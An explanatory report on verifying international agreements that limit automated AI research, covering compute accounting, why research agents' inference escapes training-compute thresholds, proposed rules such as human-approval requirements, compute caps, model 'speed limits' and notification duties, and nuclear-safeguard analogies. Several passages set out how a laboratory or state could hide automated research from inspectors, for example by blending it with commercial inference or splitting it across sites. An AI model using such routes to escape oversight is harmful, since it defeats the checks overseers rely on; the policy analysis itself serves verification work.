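# How rival states could verify the automation of AI research

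## What a verifier would be trying to see

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, from choosing ideas to running and judging experiments. In 2026 it became routine at the companies that build the most capable models, and two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), now publish figures on it. A treaty between rival states could limit the practice, delay it, or reserve certain decisions for people, but each state would want to know whether the other was complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines an agreement's verifiability as how far the states involved can determine whether the others comply, and argues that the agreement's political prospects can depend on it.

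Inspectors can count missiles, but automated AI research is an activity, and it uses the same chips and models that companies use to answer customers' questions and write ordinary software. Any plan to verify it therefore has to start with a fairly exact description of what it consists of.

### The steps of AI research

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into four steps. First, researchers come up with ideas, such as whether a new technique might improve performance or what causes a model to behave oddly, and decide which to pursue. Second, they design an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Third, they run the experiment, which can be as simple as starting a program, but for a large experiment they must spread the job over many machines, watch for signs of failure and sometimes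 step in while it runs. Finally, they analyse the results, which inform the next round of ideas.

AI can play a part in each of these stages. At the ideas stage, a model may propose or rank hypotheses. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases beating human experts. At the design stage, an AI system may write the code or produce synthetic data. During a run, it may monitor the job, detect faults and repair them. In analysis, it may draw the charts and look for patterns across many runs. Chan and colleagues use "automation" for all of this, from a researcher who asks a model for hypotheses to a team of artificial researchers that carries out the whole sequence. That definition is too broad for a treaty, because a ban on automation in that sense would cover any laboratory whose staff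 use a coding assistant.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sorts more than sixty research tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Its title refers to a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. The paper also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. At level 2, a person directs the work and the AI assists. At level 3, the AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the output. At level 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. OpenAI has since used the phases, and Anthropic has used the scale. Epoch AI concedes that the ratings are subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress by routes that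 do not resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss them, as would a treaty that took its definitions from the list.

The steps take people different amounts of time. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 said that forming hypotheses was fast and implementing them was slow. AI could therefore take over most of the working hours in a laboratory while people kept making most of the important choices, and that is roughly what has happened.

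### Training, inference and agentic workloads

Inside a data centre, research appears as workloads, the jobs that run on AI chips. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. An agentic workload is inference in which a model works through a long task by calling tools, writing code and acting on the results. Examples include a customer's agent fixing an online shop's website and a laboratory's agent fixing a training program.

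A single research project may use all of these. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one from April 2026, in which Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, which is agentic work. To test a hypothesis, they trained a strong model under weak supervision, then ran it to score its performance. A strong model trained on correct answers outperforms the weak supervisor, and Anthropic measured success as the share of that gap closed. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

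Some jobs mix the categories. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the model's parameters according to how well it did, so much of the computation goes into producing the attempts. A verifier therefore wants to find AI chips being used for agentic workloads whose task is to build or improve AI, and for the training and test runs that those agents launch.

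### How far automation has gone

By December 2026, AI systems do much of the engineering at the leading laboratories and a growing part of the experimental work. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity. In a test closer to research, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight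 hours to reach fourfold.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks researchers delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, which make up much less than all of OpenAI's research. The mix of tasks also changed over the period, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

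Choosing research directions remains mostly human work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, yet high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Anthropic tested this kind of judgement directly, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off on an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point, then had a second copy of Claude judge whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher had chosen badly, and the models won only about 20% of the time on 127 others where the researcher's move was already strong.

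Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closest to giving an overall figure. Its index applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own work and weights tasks by the human time they take. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the exact numbers warrant caution, but METR, an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, also judged that AI assistance was probably speeding up the company's progress.

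### Why a rival might want to deter it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from AI-assisted research, and explain why a rival government might see it as a danger. Their example is 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if the overall gain were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The state running the project might gain a lasting and perhaps decisive advantage over its rivals, or it might lose control of the result and endanger them along with itself. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project before either happens, by means ranging from espionage, corrupted training runs and cyberattacks to, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues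 that such deterrence would slow AI progress without permanently halting it, and would risk military escalation. That risk grows if states cannot tell a recursion from a data centre that serves a chatbot, and Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that governments need not rely on spying alone to decide what is a threat.

### What verification consists of

Verification is how one side of an agreement checks whether the other is keeping it. The verifier is the state or body that does the checking, and the inspected party, which technical papers call the prover, is the state or company being checked. The inspected party starts with a declaration, a formal statement of what it has and what it does, including how many chips it has at each site and what kinds of work they run. The verifier gathers evidence that does not rely on the inspected party's word, such as measurements inside a data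 centre, satellite images or interviews with staff. It then compares the evidence with the declaration and must reach a judgement early enough for other states to respond before the violator benefits.

Reviews of a company by an invited outsider already show how much depends on the independent part. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR found that a staff survey on the use of models had problems with its sample size and framing and was weak evidence about the overall level of risk. The evaluators saw much more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence they had found most informative,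 on the ground that it could help other AI developers. This conflict would be sharper between rival states, because the inspected party would be opening its records to a direct competitor and the verifier's government would be unlikely to accept a summary without the main evidence.

Time is the other difficulty. Anthropic's index went from under 1% to 26% in six months, so an inspector who visited every February would have found almost nothing in 2026 and learned of the change in 2027. If research sped up tenfold, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a violation that went unnoticed for three months would yield as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. Governments would then need more time to agree on what the evidence means and to act on it. Anthropic similarly says that the parties to any pause in AI development would have to settle in advance what triggers it, what lifts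 it and who adjudicates.

Opinions differ on how hard verification would be. Anthropic distinguishes verifiability from detectability, a lower standard, and thinks even detectability is much harder to achieve for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are easier to conceal than missile silos, their inputs have many other uses, and whoever continues in secret while others pause could take the lead. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. Working from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they conclude that states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe needs special verification hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, for running computations without revealing secrets. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since the hopeful one depends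 on equipment that states would first have to build and install. It also concerns AI development in general, so it doesn't settle whether a verifier could tell that agents, and not people, were directing the development.

### True, complete and compliant

Suppose a state declares three data centres and says that a tenth of their computing goes to agents working on AI research. A verifier has to ask whether the declaration is true, whether it is complete, and whether the activity breaks the rule.

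A verifier could check whether the claim is true by taking measurements at the three sites, but the parties would first have to agree on what to measure. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code, while its leaders have publicly said 90% or more. Both figures can be accurate, because the lower one covers only code merged for production, while the higher one includes scripts and experimental code. If a treaty referred to "the share of code written by AI" without specifying which code, the verifier could not call either figure false.

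Completeness concerns whether the state left anything out, such as a fourth data centre or agents that run on chips rented abroad. Perfect measurements at the three declared sites would not reveal these omissions, so the verifier has to search elsewhere without knowing whether there is anything to find. Omissions can also be unintentional. OpenAI says its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents, because the tools change so quickly. A state that meant to cheat could hide work in a similar gap and give the same explanation.

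A true and complete declaration can still describe a violation, or something alarming that the treaty allows. If Anthropic had declared its figures for August 2026 and inspectors had fully confirmed them, the company would have complied with a treaty that banned only fully autonomous AI research. Under a treaty that banned AI from leading any research task, about a quarter of its work would have been in breach. If the treaty also banned work in which AI "collaborates", more than nine tenths would have been in breach.

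## Why counting compute does not reveal automated research

To enforce a limit on how much research AI may lead, inspectors would have to establish whether people or AI did each piece of work. Computation ("compute") is much easier to measure, and earlier proposals for verifying AI agreements focused on it. These proposals typically capped the number of arithmetic operations a developer could use to train a single model. Such a cap restricts large training runs fairly well, but a laboratory could hand most of its research to AI agents without reaching the cap.

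### Why the early proposals targeted training runs

Governments had already put such numbers into their rules. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. In one of the three worked examples in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), two states agree on a limit on training compute, and each wants to know that the other's data centres stay below it. Scher and Thiergart chose this goal partly because the size of a pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, can be a rough proxy for how dangerous the model is.

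Runs of this size are hard to overlook. An H100, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or some 32,000 chips running for three months. Few companies make such chips, so inspectors could track them from the factory. The chips also work best close together, because after every step they must combine their corrections to the model's parameters over very fast connections.

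Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, the verifier tests the entries, and the data centre then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. For example, a site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. That is about half a percent of what a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations would need, so the verifier doesn't have to know what the chips did in those hours.

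The method works less well if a developer can split one run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They also say agreements might one day have to cover inference, or the training that follows pre-training. A rule on automated research would have to cover these from the start.

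### Agents add little to a training total

A training threshold counts the operations used to produce a model's parameters. When an agent reads a training program, rewrites a slow part and checks the new code, nearly all of its computation is inference, which doesn't count toward any model's total. The experiments that agents launch do involve training, but they are often small. Anthropic's April project on weak supervision, for example, used about $18,000 of computing. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, more than 7,000 times as much.

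Thresholds left out most research computing even before agents arrived. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. Even the training money went mostly to models OpenAI never released. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI also found that final runs took a small share at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers.

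Reinforcement learning makes training compute even harder to count. The model learns from many practice attempts, and the chips do the same kind of work when it writes code for practice as when it writes code for a customer. Treaty negotiators would have to decide whether these attempts count as training. If they do, the verifier must separate practice from paid work; otherwise, a developer can do a large part of a reinforcement learning run outside the limit.

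A company's total compute use can stay nearly steady while the work it supports changes sharply, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. On August 7, the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra class of models might have critical cyber capabilities, and it restricted them to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, so the total barely changed. OpenAI says only that this pattern is consistent with researchers switching to other models, and the figures cover a single week. Still, an inspector who could see only the total would not have noticed that the company had just restricted its most advanced models.

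### Research agents and commercial agents look alike

A verifier that looked for research agents' inference instead of totalling training compute would have trouble singling it out, because OpenAI's researchers and customers use the same tool. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues compared three groups who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: people with personal accounts, staff of outside organisations, and OpenAI's own workers. Codex reads files, runs commands and edits code for all of them. For each request, a model in the data centre processes text and generates more in small pieces called tokens. The chips carry out the same kinds of operation whether the code belongs to an online shop or to the program that trains OpenAI's next model.

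Customers increasingly give AI long tasks, run many agents at once and use models heavily, so these patterns are not reliable signs of AI research. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. Demand for the strongest models is rising too. Business users sent three times as many requests to large reasoning models in December as seven months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026).

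Researchers use agents more intensively than most people. The Rundown AI reports that in October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher produced more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median employee in a legal role produced 13 times as many. An inspector who already knew which accounts belonged to researchers could easily see this difference. But with data only from the chips, the inspector would struggle to distinguish a thousand researchers using several agents each from a software company whose programmers work the same way.

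Researchers may also use models that the public cannot, so identifying the model on each chip would help a verifier until the company released that model. Some customers do AI research themselves, as when a bank trains its own fraud detection system, so knowing whether a laboratory or a customer is using the chips does not reliably separate research from commercial work. Hardware measurements can distinguish some kinds of workload, but they offer little basis for telling apart two coding agents that run the same model.

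### Agents do not need to be in one place

The chips in a large training run must be closely connected because they exchange so much data. One full set of corrections to a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, at two bytes per number. But agents can share what they learn as text, and a report as long as a novel takes up about a megabyte. Each copy of a model needs only enough chips to hold its parameters and serve its users, so a laboratory could run copies in different buildings and let the agents exchange files.

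One of the more promising safeguards against secret training would still allow automated research. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a connection to the outside that is fast enough for inference text and too slow to pass training data between groups. A data centre built this way could not contribute efficiently to a large distributed training run, but it could host research agents all day.

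According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half. Inspectors who visited only the buildings that AI companies own would therefore miss most of the places where agents could run, even if the state had declared every chip and no covert compute existed.

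### What $2,400 a day adds up to

OpenAI's November report can be used to estimate how much research agents would add to a compute account. The company valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day. If 1,000 researchers, a round number chosen for illustration, each used that amount, the total would be $2.4 million a day, or about $0.9 billion a year. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

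Agents costing $0.9 billion would be harder to notice the more a company spends on compute. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue, a rough guide to what it spends on running models for customers, was $7.5 billion in 2025. The agents would come to about 12% of that. But inference has grown since then, and Epoch AI says that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. If OpenAI divides that roughly evenly between inference and research, as it did in 2025, inference would cost about $25 billion, and the agents would come to 3.5% of it. They would be less than 2% of the whole $50 billion, so a verifier could account for 98% of OpenAI's compute spending and still miss them entirely.

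The estimate has two weaknesses, one that makes it too low and one that makes it too high. First, it uses the median researcher's spending, which is lower than the average because the heaviest users spend far more. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 a day for the top researchers. In OpenAI's August figures, the median was just over $600 and the 90th percentile just over $7,000. With the top tenth at $7,000 or more and the next four tenths at $600 or more, the average must have been at least $940, over one and a half times the median. If spending followed a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that often fits such data, the average would have been about six times the median. The same ratio in October would raise the yearly total for 1,000 researchers from $0.9 billion to about $5.5 billion.

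The second weakness is that OpenAI valued the work at the list price an outside customer would pay, which includes a margin over cost. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin was 33% in 2025, so serving customers cost about two thirds of what they paid. At that ratio, $0.9 billion of agent use would cost about $0.6 billion to supply, though a company-wide margin is a rough guide to the cost of one product.

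Agent use is also growing very fast. Emberson fitted trends to the company's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, and the median's rise from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October agrees with that rate. Three more doublings would bring the median to $19,200 a day, or $7 billion a year for 1,000 researchers. Growth that fast cannot last long, because the chips would run out. While it lasts, a compute account would show it as more inference, the same way it would show a surge of new customers.

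Counting chips also understates how much agent work they can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same amount of compute could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. A cap on the number of chips would limit how much work research agents could do, but that limit would rise every year unless the parties kept lowering the cap.

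### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

The best argument for counting compute is that although an agent can propose a thousand changes to a training method, testing them requires training runs. If the number of experiments sets the pace of AI research, a treaty could cap the compute that a laboratory spends on experiments without restricting the agents. The cap would apply to the total compute for all experiments, including the thousands of small runs that fall below any threshold for a single model.

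Such a cap would cover a very large amount of hardware. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using compute equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about half of it for research and development. OpenAI describes compute as a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. In August, the company recorded its highest number of experiments per active experimenter since it began counting in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal, so the figures can't show whether Codex or the added compute allowed researchers to run more experiments.

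Economists describe the question with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The inputs here are research labour, whether human or artificial, and compute for experiments. In a standard model that gives them equal weight,

progress = (½Cᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute in research. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1 and compute stays at today's level, progress approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its present speed, however many agents the laboratory adds. The ceiling is twofold at σ = 0.5, about fivefold at 0.7, and 512-fold at 0.9, which is too high to matter much in practice. A modest change in σ can therefore determine whether a cap on experiments would work.

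The sceptics Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research depends on experiments and other inputs besides thinking, so adding a large number of artificial researchers would speed it up less than proportionally. Sceptics can also point to economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between machinery and labour across the economy, most of which are below 1. But those estimates come from factories and offices, where people could not make existing machines several times more productive by rewriting their software.

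Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Measuring compute directly, they estimated σ at about 2.6, which would make a cap easy to overcome with more labour. The estimate fell to around zero when they adjusted for the growing size of the best models, on the view that useful experiments have to grow with them. If σ is that low, extra labour would achieve almost nothing without extra compute. The data can't show which estimate is right, because they cover only four companies, in years when people did nearly all the research.

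*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether AI research could speed itself up if the supply of chips stopped growing. The answer depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If that number is above one, each round of improvement produces a larger next round. At 1.2, for instance, doubling the effort would make software 2.3 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson think past progress in AI software makes a number above one plausible. They accept that experiments could become a bottleneck, but more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and able AI researchers might choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones.

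More recent estimates are of how much faster researchers would have to work for overall AI progress to double in speed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses about five times faster and attributes a figure of about eight to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic had written that a doubling would take productivity gains roughly ten times larger than those it observed, which Redwood Research interprets as working about 40 times faster. If the speed of progress grew as a fixed power of labour, a hundredfold increase in labour would make progress about 7 times faster on the first estimate, 4.6 times on the second and 2.4 times on the third, and even that last speedup would matter to a rival.

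Evidence from inside a laboratory does not yet show a ceiling. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic's compute was growing at the same time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nobody has observed a leading laboratory with many agents and a fixed supply of compute, the situation a cap would create.

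A cap on experiments is therefore worth seriously considering as a way to slow AI progress, and it may work better than the most optimistic accounts of automation imply. But states would still need to verify automation separately. Two laboratories could both comply with the cap and use the same amount of compute for experiments, even if people chose and ran the experiments in one and agents did so in the other. The second laboratory might get much more from each run. The cap would also become less restrictive over time, because if compute efficiency doubled, a laboratory could run twice as many equivalent experiments under it.

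Negotiators would also have to choose carefully between capping operations and capping chip-hours. Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to use chips less fully than final training runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while people look for faults. A cap on chip-hours, unlike a cap on operations, would count this idle time, so agents that kept the chips busy could do more work within the same hours.

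A cap on research compute would need a reliable way to separate research from other uses. Anthropic has proposed publishing how it allocates its compute, which would give a verifier a starting figure. But a laboratory could honestly classify the inference used by its research agents as research, as general staff use or as part of the service it also provides to customers, and its reported research total would depend on that choice.

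## Choosing the rule and what states must declare

A laboratory's reported research total depends on how it classifies its agents' work, so the parties to a treaty would have to define the categories themselves. Which categories they need depends on the rule they choose. Proposals so far fall into four kinds: a ban on AI improving AI without human approval, a cap on the compute used for AI research, a mandatory waiting period before a new model may help build the next, and a requirement to notify other states when automation reaches an agreed level.

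### A ban on research without human approval

In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called for a red line that would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves unless people explicitly approve and take part. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

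Negotiators would first have to decide what needs approval. If one signature covers a whole project, agents could work on it for months without further checks. Requiring a signature for every edit to a program would halt most current work at the leading laboratories. A workable rule would probably fall between these two, and might cover every experiment above a certain size and every change to how a leading model is trained. The verifier would then need a complete list of those actions, a record of who approved each one and when, and evidence that the agent could not have gone ahead without approval.

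Even a perfect set of signatures might mean little. When AI "leads" a task on Epoch AI's scale, a person still approves the result, so the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude led in August 2026 would comply with this kind of ban. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that approval is meaningless unless the approver understands the work. They propose that independent auditors pick a finished piece of research and question the people responsible, who may not use AI to answer. Those people would have to explain the design, the code's behaviour and the process in depth, but not why the model behaves as it does, which nobody in the industry can fully explain. If they failed, work that depended on the research would stop until they had corrected the failure.

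The audits would only need to cover a sample. If one piece of research in ten would fail, 22 audits have a 90% chance of catching at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the method at a leading laboratory, and they designed it for auditors the company has let in. An inspector from a rival state would be asking a company's best researchers to explain their newest methods in detail, which the company would be very reluctant to allow.

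### A cap on compute for research

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets the cap indirectly, through minimum shares of compute for other uses. In its main example, a company must spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The proposal is for American law, but the paper says it could also work internationally.

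To enforce this rule, a verifier would have to know a company's total compute and the purpose of each large block of work. Confirming that "external" work really is external would be hardest. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and then buy the data, or it could train on records of customer sessions. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on any data retained from external use. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check compliance with both bans.

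Developers could also hide capabilities research within safety research, because much safety work also makes models more capable. AI Futures Project would rather require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research than have auditors separate the two. A company would then have to share any capabilities advance it had paid for with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to do such work under the safety label. However, researchers may keep their most advanced methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, so the proposal would start the safety share at about 5% and allow auditors to approve exceptions. Between rival states, publication would have a further drawback, since each would give the other its safety research along with any capability insights that remained in it.

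A cap written as a share also has a loophole that a fixed amount doesn't. A company that doubled its chips could double its capability research and still stay at 5%.

### A wait before a new model may help build the next

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants American law to include a "speed limit", one of five principles for legislation he lists in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The limit would temporarily bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day limit as an experiment, and can still use the new model for safety and security work in that period (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

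Critics think 14 days is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in either case, because the previous model could continue the research. AI Futures Project suggests a much longer gap, allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research. Its modelling suggests that this rule would allow faster progress at first than the project's minimum compute shares would, but would slow progress more once models became very capable.

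For any of these versions, a verifier would have to determine when training ended, whether the new model was enough of an advance for the wait to apply, and which model each research agent used in the meantime. The end of training is hard to pin down because laboratories go on adjusting a model for months. If small updates don't restart the wait, a laboratory could declare a model finished early and keep improving it during the wait, but if every update does, routine repairs would keep the model out of research indefinitely. Anthropic's commitment covers the days after training, so a treaty would also need a rule for unfinished versions, which may already be useful to researchers.

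The exemption for safety work would also complicate verification. An agent fixing a bug in a training program might be doing safety research or building the next model, and the verifier would have to read its instructions to find out. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make such judgements, but it would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

### A duty to notify

The least demanding rule would leave laboratories free to automate, as long as each government told the others when its laboratories reached an agreed level of automation. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend that developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research. Under a treaty, the government would then have to pass an agreed part of that information to its rivals.

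The level is hard to define. Clymer and colleagues say that AI has automated most of a laboratory's research when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. This threshold is easy to understand but almost impossible to observe, because no laboratory will give up its agents or lay off half its research staff to find out. They explicitly offer it as an aid to communication, not as a trigger for action.

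Companies have set their own thresholds, which Chan and colleagues collected in March 2026. Each measures something different, so one laboratory could pass Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's on different dates. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, within a single year. OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model as helpful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Google DeepMind's threshold applies to models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

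A treaty could set a level that is easier to observe, such as AI leading a quarter of research on Epoch AI's scale, which Anthropic had passed by August 2026. The verifier would need to establish when the laboratory crossed the level and when notice arrived. Crossing is legal under this rule, so a laboratory has less reason to hide it than under a ban. It still has some reason to, because notice might prompt a rival to speed up or to prepare the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

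### Declarations under nuclear safeguards

States have long made declarations of this sort. Under nuclear safeguards, a country with civilian reactors declares its nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and inspectors check the declaration. For each area of a plant, the operator takes the opening stock of, say, plutonium, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is physically there. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for", and a large one needs an explanation.

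*Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), warns that writers on AI tend to confuse IAEA safeguards with arms control. Under safeguards, the IAEA monitors a country's civilian nuclear programme for timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of material. Arms control verification lets states check each other's compliance with limits they have negotiated, using methods that range from very intrusive inspections to entirely remote monitoring. A treaty on automated research would be arms control, since each state would want to check a rival, but it could borrow the form of its declarations from safeguards.

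A false declaration can be valuable to inspectors. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. The agency's analysis of samples from the site indicated several separations. North Korea then refused inspectors access to two sites that might have explained the discrepancy. The IAEA didn't know how much plutonium was missing, but it had a specific statement that the evidence contradicted. That is a much stronger basis for a demand than a general suspicion.

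The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weaker on what is counted, because plutonium can be weighed whatever a state calls it, while an hour of research by an agent leaves nothing behind to weigh. The nearest equivalent in AI is the chip-hour, the unit used in compute accounting. Nuclear safeguards have also had to extend beyond material. After inspectors found Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol under which states also declare certain nuclear research that involves no nuclear material.

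### What a laboratory could report

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures for automated research, six of which would suit a regular declaration. Another, compute efficiency, is relevant to the pace of progress. They also rate how sensitive each measure would be to share, but they mainly consider sharing with the public, auditors and domestic regulators. Sharing with a rival government would be more sensitive than sharing with any of these.

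**Distribution of compute use.** A laboratory would add up the operations it spends on each stage of training, on evaluation, on experiments, on internal inference such as coding agents, and on serving customers. Software could label jobs as they enter the cluster, and a second program could sort the agents' logs. If internal inference grows faster than inference for customers, automation is a more likely explanation than the company's general growth. But automation would seem to fall if a more efficient model did the same research with less compute, and would seem to rise if sales slumped. Companies also draw the categories differently. Chan and colleagues rate this measure as highly sensitive because it shows competitors how much compute a company has and what it gets from it. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing even the compute they used for pre-training.

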